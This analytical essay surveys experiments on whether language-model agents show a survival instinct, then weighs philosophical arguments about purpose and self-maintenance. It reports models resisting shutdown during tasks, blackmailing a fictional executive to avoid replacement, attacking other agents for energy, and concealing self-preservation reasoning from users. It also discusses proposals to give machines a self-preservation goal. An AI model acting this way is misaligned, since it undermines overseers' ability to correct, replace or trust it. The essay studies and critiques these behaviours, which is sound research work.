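Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used one unit of energy per step when it stayed still and two when it moved, and it gained 50 when it stepped onto a square with food. An agent that ran out of energy died and left the simulation. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but gave them no goal and didn't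 tell them to stay alive.

The agents looked for food anyway. Alone on the grid, GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, though moving at every step would have used only 400.

These agents had no task that would give them a reason to value energy, but their instructions were not entirely neutral. Masumori and Ikegami warned the agents that they could die, and in at least one experiment they also showed each agent its age in "steps survived" and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A person who read these instructions would probably guess that the goal was to stay alive, and a model trained on human text may do the same.

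In the harshest experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials. An attack could gain an agent at most 20 units, which would last 20 steps if it stood still.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 percent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But GPT-4o may have been continuing whichever kind of story the prompt suggested. The samples were also probably small, since all the percentages are multiples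 of one sixth, which fits six trials per condition. GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five trials to one.

### Giving up the treasure

Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would give up a job to stay alive. They told each agent to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. The danger this time was poison rather than running out of energy. The route was safe on one map but crossed a poison zone on the other, where the researchers warned the agents that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

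| Model | Kept to the task, safe route | Kept to the task, poison route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival ahead of the task, but the task itself gives an agent a reason to avoid the poison, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. The three models that always kept to the task advanced about 6.7 squares on the poison route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one. The poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure, in which case the agents that turned back would not have collected it by continuing either.

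The test would be better if the poison acted slowly enough for an agent to collect the treasure before it died. The task would then give the agent no reason to turn back, so any refusal must have another cause.

### Agents that let themselves run down

Some language-model agents do too little to stay alive even when they have the means. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. The agents' energy declined over time, and they had more than 120 tools for working, talking, voting and looking after themselves. The towns had the same roles and rules but ran on different models.

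Euronews (2026) reports that the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but its agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. The Claude agents all survived. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the Grok town lost all ten agents within four days, while the Gemini town kept all ten despite conflict and property destruction. With only one town for each model, some of these differences could be chance. Still, the GPT-5-mini agents were active for days without securing their energy, and they stopped because nobody else did it for them.

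Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, did tell their agents to stay active, and they charged them for thinking. Each agent paid for every token, or piece of text, that it generated. The cost was

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model. An agent of size 9 that generated 2,000 tokens paid 90 units, while one of size 4 paid 60. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units for a correct answer to an exam question, depending on its difficulty, and nothing for a wrong one. An agent with no energy left could restart only if another agent donated some.

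When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds of every run. The two larger ones tended to use more energy than they gained, even when the researchers deducted the same amount per token from every model. When the goal was to maximise the whole group's energy, agents donated energy to restart others, and some deactivated themselves by doing so, even though they also had instructions to survive.

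### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the main experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

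In the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it and in 7 of 100 runs with one, according to Chin. The Claude and Gemini models nearly always allowed the shutdown. In a later, larger version, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs without the instruction. With the instruction, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate dropped to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

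Palisade tested a robot in December 2025. Chin reports that it showed some resistance to shutdown, and that instructing it to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Without figures for how often this happened, the result shows only that the behaviour can also occur outside a simulated computer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini might be resisting shutdown because they were unsure which instruction had priority. They told the models that allowing shutdown did, and explained what to do when the warning came. "Revisiting the shutdown problem" reports that this eliminated the resistance, even when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. All three models also complied every time when the researchers asked for shutdown only after the problems were finished.

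The threat of being wiped made no difference, which counts against the idea that the three models placed a strong final value on running. The results don't show whether the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear or because they valued running as a means of finishing the task. A model that has to finish a set of problems has a reason to keep running. If it is told that allowing shutdown matters more, its overall goal changes and that reason no longer decides what it does. Clearer instructions should therefore reduce resistance whichever explanation is right.

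Grok 4 is harder to explain because it kept resisting shutdown after fairly clear instructions, and the DeepMind team didn't test it. Thorstad points out that this one model out of thirteen accounts for most of the remaining problem, and that the task involved no serious harm.

### Replacement at a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how sixteen models from several companies would act when faced with replacement. They gave each model a business goal and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was also having an affair. The researchers had removed milder ways for the model to protect its goal, and they counted how often it resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the company's later work, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

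In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said the situation was a test. They also note that the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful actions, and that rules against blackmail made it less frequent but did not eliminate it.

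*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the blackmail results weak evidence of self-preservation. Some models reasoned about their value to the company rather than about their own survival. The experiment also made a harmful act the only way to protect the model's goal, so blackmail may have been an attempt to solve the problem the researchers had set. The review concludes that it isn't yet possible to tell from the evidence whether the models showed instrumental self-preservation or simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario.

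In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded that the main cause of the behaviour was a gap in the company's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or whether it had spread from training on other skills. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from human text about how an AI behaves. Anthropic said that this text portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026).

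Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

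Training on examples in which an AI avoided the harmful act reduced the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent.

This is good evidence that human text affects the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that such text caused it. Training a model to behave ethically could stop it from blackmailing people whether it had copied a story or worked out that blackmail would protect its goal. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* gives more direct evidence that text can cause such behaviour. Models showed more self-preservation when their example answers gave them a personal stake in continuing than when the answers mentioned only practical losses.

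The evidence against reinforcement learning as a cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues found that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but they used tasks designed to teach harmlessness. They didn't test rewards for solving maths and coding problems, which Palisade suspects are responsible.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But a perfect score can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test brought its rate of misbehavior close to zero, but that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

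### Separating an agent's fate from its task

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, including some of the newest. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, pass its work to a replacement or give up computing power. Another language model judges the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules check whether the agent let the necessary step happen.

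One study defines self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, for whatever reason. It found this behavior in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 percent of those cases the necessary step never happened. The rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also had some of the lowest rates, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 percent, so newer models aren't always less prone to it. In 43 percent of its cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the person, which many owners would consider reasonable.

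Agents resisted most often when the person asked them to give up access or computing power. They resisted in 69 percent of these runs, far more often than when asked to accept shutdown. These runs are the closest the benchmark comes to testing an immediate instrumental value. The ranking is rough, though, because two of the nine types of decision had only two scenarios each.

In twelve scenarios, the researchers changed one condition at a time. The table gives percentages of all runs:

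| Condition | Agent resisted and the step didn't happen | Agent resisted and cited its own fate | Agent resisted and cited its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent faces deletion, and its work will probably fail without it | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Agent faces deletion, but its work will get done without it | 16% | 10% | 6% |

In the bottom row, which resembles the coffee errand with a second robot, resistance in which the agent cited the task fell by half. Resistance in which the agent cited its own fate didn't change, but it fell sharply when the agent faced restriction instead of deletion. Both patterns occurred in the same set of models.

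An agent's stated reason may not be its real one. In 35 of the 79 runs where gpt-oss-120b resisted, its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who stood to lose from it. On a short knowledge test, agents showed self-preservation in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5 percent when the score had no consequences.

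Other pairs gave different results. Agents resisted uninstalling themselves in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when their memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents improperly protected an ordinary software tool from removal in a cost cut in 64 percent of runs, and themselves in 51 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that agents favored themselves over the tool.

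The simulated person usually stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real owner might have repeated the request. Some agents also suspected a test. In 95 percent of the runs with saved reasoning, Kimi K3 reasoned that it was probably being tested, yet it still showed self-preservation in 29 percent.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The task explains Palisade's results fairly well, and human text probably explains part of the blackmail. Neither explains everything that Zhang and colleagues found.

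If a model values staying on only because its task requires it, that value should disappear when the work is finished, as it seemed to in the DeepMind test. But confusion about instructions should disappear then too, because the instructions no longer conflict. To tell the two apart, researchers could state clearly that the model may decide whether to allow a shutdown, and vary only whether another system will finish its work. If the model resisted only when no other system would finish its work, unclear instructions couldn't be the reason.

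If reinforcement learning teaches models to get around obstacles, they should do this even when the obstacle doesn't threaten them. For example, a model might open a locked file that it was told to leave alone. The habit should get stronger as training continues, so a developer could test for it by comparing versions of one model saved at different stages.

If a model's survival talk is copied from human text, it should vary with the story the model is given. GPT-4o attacked less often when Masumori and Ikegami mentioned a game, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name. A model that consistently valued its own running as an end in itself should be less sensitive to such changes. It should resist shutdown even after finishing its work, under clear instructions, and whatever name it is given. It should also resist more to keep itself running than to keep an ordinary tool running.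 No model in these experiments did all of this, but no experiment combined all the conditions.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons possible during ordinary work. It inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in an agent's coding session. The agent can check a digital signature to confirm that the request is genuine, so a refusal is harder to explain as caution about a fake message.

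### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that had to pay for its own computing would have a practical reason to value its power supply. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), such an agent breaks even if its expected revenue over a chosen period covers the cost of running its model, using tools, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed attempts.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the real internet. They gave the agents memory, accounts and a starting balance of $600, and treated an empty budget as death. After the researchers removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, the agents started many more activities unprompted. But the researchers changed other things in the same period and can't say how much removing the instruction mattered.

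The money ran out before any agent had earned enough to keep running. From 9 May 2026, the researchers gave them $15 a day to keep them going. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had written and published, the first income any of them had earned independently. By mid-June, the agents had run for about twelve weeks, mostly on the researchers' money.

The agents struggled partly because websites expect human users and block agents with phone checks and similar barriers. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that solves set tasks well is much worse at finding work that would keep it running. Early on, for example, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes during the night and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

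Even an agent that is good at its work may not cover its costs. On the funding site Manifund, a developer describes giving an agent a server, 21.5 USDC (a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit) and the job of paying for itself. The agent entered 50 paid challenges, had no entries rejected and won two, one of them against 128 people. After a month it had earned 1.11 USDC. The server cost the developer roughly $10 a day, so this would have covered less than three hours of server time.

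Breaking even would not make such an agent independent of people. "Self-Sovereign Agent" points out that an agent with plenty of money may still depend on a particular server or account, and that shutting down the server can stop the agent.

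## Whether having a purpose requires self-maintenance

An agent that can't pay for its server loses its power, but a system with all the power it needs can also be inert if nothing motivates it to act. Some philosophers think every machine is inert in this second sense, however busy it looks, unless it has to keep itself going. Bruiger holds a version of this view. It goes well beyond the older claim that reasoning alone doesn't motivate anyone to act.

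### What Hume's argument supports

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), called reason "perfectly inert", meaning that reasoning alone can neither produce nor prevent an action. He argues for this in an earlier section of the same book, *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and the total would not move him to act otherwise. Similarly, knowing that one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both.

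Hume also argues that a belief is true or false depending on whether it agrees with something, such as a fact. A desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false, and reasoning can't refute it. Reasoning can change a desire only indirectly, by exposing a mistake about the thing desired or about how to get it.

Yudkowsky's simple decision system shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose that the coffee robot has a full battery and predicts everything correctly, but its utility function gives every outcome the same number, *u*. The probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so for every action *A*,

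EU(*A*) = Σ *u* × P(*O* | *A*) = *u*.

Fetching coffee, driving to the charger and standing still all score *u*. The robot might still move if its program breaks ties at random, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal. If a programmer raises the number for outcomes with coffee on the desk, actions that make coffee more likely will score higher, and the robot will have a reason to set out even if the programmer adds nothing about electricity.

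Hume also lists "the love of life" as one instinct among several, beside benevolence, resentment and kindness to children, so a creature without it could still have plenty of reasons to act. He thinks it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. He says that willing a means is "only secondary" and ends as soon as a person learns that the means won't work. If a system values charge only as a means to another goal, that value behaves the same way.

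Hume adds that people often mistake a calm desire for a conclusion of reason, because neither produces much feeling. This mistake may help explain why it can seem obvious that any intelligent system would want to keep running. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

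Immanuel Kant and many later philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that reason can move people by itself. If they are right, a reasoner needs even less to act than Hume thought, and it still doesn't need to value its power supply.

### Jonas and the torpedo

Hume's argument doesn't settle where a system's values have to come from. The coffee robot got its value from a programmer. In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a machine doesn't have a purpose just because it was built to pursue a target.

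Jonas was answering the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues, who had argued ten years earlier that some machines are purposeful in themselves. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any final state. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is heading for one, so they counted it as purposeful. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one. His argument runs roughly like this:

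1. A thing has a purpose of its own only if something matters to it.
2. Something can matter to a thing only if the thing's existence depends on what it does.
3. An organism has to keep taking in and using matter in order to exist, whereas a machine exists whether it is running or not.
4. So an organism can have purposes of its own, and a machine like the torpedo can't.

If this argument works, making the coffee robot value electricity wouldn't give it a purpose. A robot that drove to its charger every night would still exist if it stopped. It would stand with a flat battery until somebody plugged it in, and then carry on. To have a purpose in Jonas's sense, it would need a body that fell apart when it stopped working.

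Organisms and machines differ less than the argument implies. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, and the embryos continue to exist with almost no chemical activity. Jonas could answer that a thawed embryo has to stay chemically active, whereas an owner can stop and restart a robot as often as they like. That difference is real, but it isn't clear why being easy to restart would prevent anything from mattering to a machine. If doctors learned to freeze and revive adults safely, those adults would presumably still care about their children.

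It is also doubtful that things matter only to a being whose existence depends on its actions. A dying woman may care a great deal about who gets her house, though nothing she does about it will keep her alive. Jonas's defenders can reply that she is a living thing, and that all such concerns grow out of an organism's concern for itself. But that is a claim about where concerns come from, and she still isn't trying to survive when she writes her will.

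### Standards that come from the system

Jonas influenced enactivism, a school of thought that explains minds by the way living things keep themselves going. One of its leading writers, Ezequiel Di Paolo, argued in 2005 that a system needs more than the ability to produce its own parts to have a purpose. That ability determines whether a cell is alive, but doesn't by itself make one way of being alive better for the cell than another. Di Paolo added a requirement called adaptivity, which is the ability to register a drift towards breakdown and act to reverse it. For example, a bacterium short of food might swim towards sugar. Sugar is then good for the bacterium, whether or not an observer judges it to be.

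In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde developed a definition of agency along these lines. The argument behind it can be put as follows:

1. An agent marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity.
2. An agent is the source of some of its dealings with its surroundings, as a fish is when it swims but not when a current carries it.
3. An agent's actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself.
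4. Such a standard comes from being precarious, which means that the system's processes would run down without the activity that they jointly keep up.
5. So an agent is a precarious system that acts to keep itself going.

The coffee robot drives itself down the street, so it is arguably the source of some of its interactions with its surroundings. But engineers set the boundary between the robot and its surroundings, and a person who wanted coffee set the standard for success. If the robot spills the cup, it fails by that person's standard but is no closer to breaking down.

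However, an agent's own standards can have little to do with its survival. A pianist who can't play a passage as well as she wants has failed by her own standard, though she is in no danger. Enactivists can explain this by extending self-maintenance from bodies to habits. A habit lasts only as long as someone exercises it, so it is precarious too. On this view, the pianist is maintaining a way of life as well as a body.

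In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot with habits of this kind. Each movement strengthened the robot's tendency to move the same way in similar circumstances, and unused tendencies faded. Some patterns of movement then kept themselves going.

Habits make the theory more believable as an account of people, but they make electricity less important to it. A robot could have precarious habits even if it ran on mains power that never failed. It would have to keep up those habits, but none of them would have to involve its power supply.

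### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio based an engineering proposal on the link between life and purpose. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) observes that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking "whose goals?" Man and Damasio think that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as organisms do.

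Man and Damasio's argument starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself steady. In creatures with minds, feelings reflect how well this process is working and help to guide behaviour. A machine that regulated a vulnerable body in the same way might therefore acquire something like feelings, and with them its own reason to care what it did. Man and Damasio suggest building such machines from soft materials with many sensors, so that they could register damage to themselves.

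Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their explanation of why "today's robots lack feelings", which is that designers didn't make the robots represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. This explanation depends heavily on what "experience" means. A laptop registers a low battery and warns its owner, but hardly anybody thinks it feels hungry. Lewis and Cañamero's robot went further by weighing its hunger against its thirst, but all it could lose was a number in a program. A robot with a body that can tear has more to lose, but even if it protected its skin well, that would not show whether it felt anything.

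Man and Damasio also make a practical claim that is easier to check. They expect machines of this kind to work better across a range of environments. Engineers could test this by giving the same jobs to two soft robots, one with self-preservation as a goal of its own and one that protects itself only when doing so helps with its job. The second robot would still look after its arm if it understood that it couldn't carry coffee with a torn one. The first might do better when it was hard to work out how damage would affect the job.

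A separate goal of survival is a drawback when a job calls for the machine's destruction. A fire service that sends a robot into a burning building to find people wants it to keep searching even if it won't get out, but a robot that ranked its survival above its tasks would turn back.

Man and Damasio recommend self-preservation as a way to make machines more capable and give them goals of their own. Their argument doesn't show that a machine without it does nothing, and the chess program can beat opponents without having a body to protect.

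### Land's claim that only the drives are real

Nick Land doesn't deny that machines can have purposes, but he thinks that there are very few real ones. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes a blog post in which Land argues that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". These are the tendencies that Omohundro expects in almost any advanced system. In the quoted passages, Land reasons as follows:

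1. Almost any final goal requires self-preservation, efficiency, the acquisition of resources, and creativity.
2. Nature has never produced a final value except by "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", that is, by letting a means grow out of proportion.
3. Nobody who takes science seriously can look for purposes outside nature.
4. So these drives are the only real purposes.

Pollack thinks it irrefutable that goals bring requirements, since anyone who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read. He finds the claim about nature plausible, because love, loyalty and a sense of justice may all have spread by helping people's ancestors pass on their genes. But he says Land can only take it on faith that the search for purposes outside nature can't succeed.

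Pollack also points out that if nature is all there is, people are free to choose any goals they like, including loving their neighbours. This is a good reply to Land. If no value has authority from outside nature, then neither does self-preservation, and being older or more widespread doesn't make it more real.

Land's account of where values come from counts against his conclusion. On that account, a means becomes an end when an agent values it far out of proportion to its usefulness, as a miser does with money and the maze-playing agent did with keys. If every final value began this way, there would be many final values besides Omohundro's drives.

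The origin of a value therefore doesn't determine what someone who holds it now wants. Parental love probably evolved because it helped parents spread their genes. But adoptive parents love children who don't carry their genes, and learning about the evolutionary explanation won't change what they want for those children.

The same distinction weakens the appeal to life's origins in Jonas's defence. All the purposes we know of may have begun with organisms that had to feed themselves, but that doesn't mean that only things that feed themselves can have purposes. Similarly, writing began with records of grain and taxes, but texts can be about other subjects.

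### Freestone's claim that survival comes first

Jamie Freestone's *There is only one goal or drive* reaches a conclusion close to Land's with a shorter argument. Freestone argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, after which it can't pursue goals. Every other goal therefore requires self-perpetuation, which itself requires no other goal. He concludes that if anything deserves to be called a final goal, self-perpetuation does. He admits that his starting point is a tautology, and he doubts that goals in the usual sense exist.

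The argument depends on inferring that a system aims at what it needs, the same step that Bruiger called a non sequitur. It also depends on inferring that a system that lasts must maintain itself. But a factory's welding arm may last for decades because electricians maintain it. Similarly, Drexler argues that developers can keep an AI system running because it is useful to them.

Freestone's own examples show a gap between pursuing a task and maintaining oneself. He writes that an AI that manages his schedule had better help itself to continue, because otherwise it will probably vanish after he is done with it. But if it vanishes only then, it has already managed the schedule. He also imagines a powerful AI that kills everyone while pursuing a task and then stops because nobody is left to run the power plants. This would be terrible, but it would require a system that could do an enormous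 amount without any drive to keep itself going.

Freestone's main example from nature is *Aliivibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds the bacteria sugar, and their glow hides its silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium releases a small amount of a signalling substance, which drifts away in open water but builds up inside the squid until the bacteria detect it and begin to glow. Freestone says that the bacteria glow because glowing helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be backward to treat survival as a by-product of the glow.

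Freestone is surely right about the bacteria, because their light evolved by natural selection. An office lamp also gives light and depends on others for energy, but we explain it by its owner's need for light to read by, not by its ancestors' survival. Freestone's argument shows what to expect of things that evolve on their own. Whether AI systems will be among them depends on how people select and copy them.

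A reader of Freestone's essay objected that many people want sex without wanting children, so a mind can pursue something other than the reproduction that gave rise to it. The reader thought an AI might similarly aim to satisfy its developers rather than to get the upgrades this would bring. Freestone replied that if enough people gave up having children, humanity would start to disappear. That is true of the species, but each of those people would still have had a goal and acted on it.

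### Whether intelligence changes the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts both Land and Freestone, because it allows even a superintelligent system to care only about counting grains of sand. Land could accept that someone might build such a system and still predict that it wouldn't last. In his view, a system that puts everything into improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves an outside goal.

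The thesis doesn't rule out that prediction, because it concerns which systems are possible, not which ones will win. Land's forecast depends on how freely AI systems come to compete, which Boudry and Friederich think people can control. Even if he is right, a sand-counting system that loses the competition still had a purpose, though it failed to achieve it.

To support his view, Land imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to trust something more than intelligence to tell him what is right. But Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or think harder about which changes to his values he would accept.

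The AI researcher Jessica Taylor takes a position between Land's and Bostrom's, called the obliqueness thesis, that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but not all agents end up with the same values. Taylor rejects full convergence because even the standard models of ideal reasoning leave some things open, including the utility function. Taylor also denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change.

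Taylor argues that agents express their values in concepts, and that intelligent agents replace their concepts with better ones. Suppose the coffee robot learns about decaf and drinks made from roasted chicory. Its goal was coffee, but nothing in its old picture of the world determined whether these drinks counted as coffee. A more intelligent robot would notice more such cases and have to settle them somehow, so learning would change what it tried to bring about.

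Another argument is that an agent's choices don't reveal how much they depend on its beliefs and how much on its values. Suppose that a robot must bring a customer either coffee or tea and thinks the customer is equally likely to want each. It assigns a value of 3 to bringing coffee to someone who wants coffee and 2 to bringing tea to someone who wants tea. Coffee has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and tea has 0.5 × 2 = 1. A second robot assigns 2.5 to bringing either drink to someone who wants it, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the customer wants coffee. Its expected values are 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 for coffee and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 for tea. Both robots bring coffee, so an observer couldn't tell from this choice which beliefs and values led to it.

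Taylor infers that if better reasoning changes beliefs, we shouldn't expect a separate set of values that it never changes. This seems more convincing for a brain or a trained network than for a robot whose programmer can look up the value of coffee in its utility function. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are closer to changing together than to being independent, but admits that it isn't clear what such a guess would measure.

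If Taylor is right, designers can't assume that a system will keep exactly the goal they gave it as it becomes more intelligent. But the coffee robot's new goal would come from what it learned about coffee. The argument doesn't imply that the robot would begin to value its battery as an end in itself.

### Behaviour and the word "purpose"

Suppose an office worker plugs in the coffee robot every evening, and every morning it brings coffee. Jonas and Bostrom could agree on everything the robot will do and still disagree about whether it has a purpose. Watching it for longer wouldn't help them, because they disagree about what the word "purpose" means, or about what has to be true of a thing before the word applies.

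Jonas's account can still affect what an owner owes a robot, even if it makes no difference to whether the robot fetches the coffee. If nothing matters to the robot, nothing can go badly for it, and its owner can unplug it without wronging it. A machine of the kind that Man and Damasio propose might have interests of its own, and its owner might owe it something.

Other claims in the dispute concern behaviour. Freestone doubts that an AI system can actively pursue any particular task until it is good at preserving itself. Evidence from language-model agents counts against this, since Masumori and colleagues found that a model could be good at set tasks and much worse at supporting itself. Land predicts which systems will win an open competition, and Man and Damasio predict which robots will cope best with changing surroundings. Either prediction could be correct without showing that a system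 has to look after itself to act.
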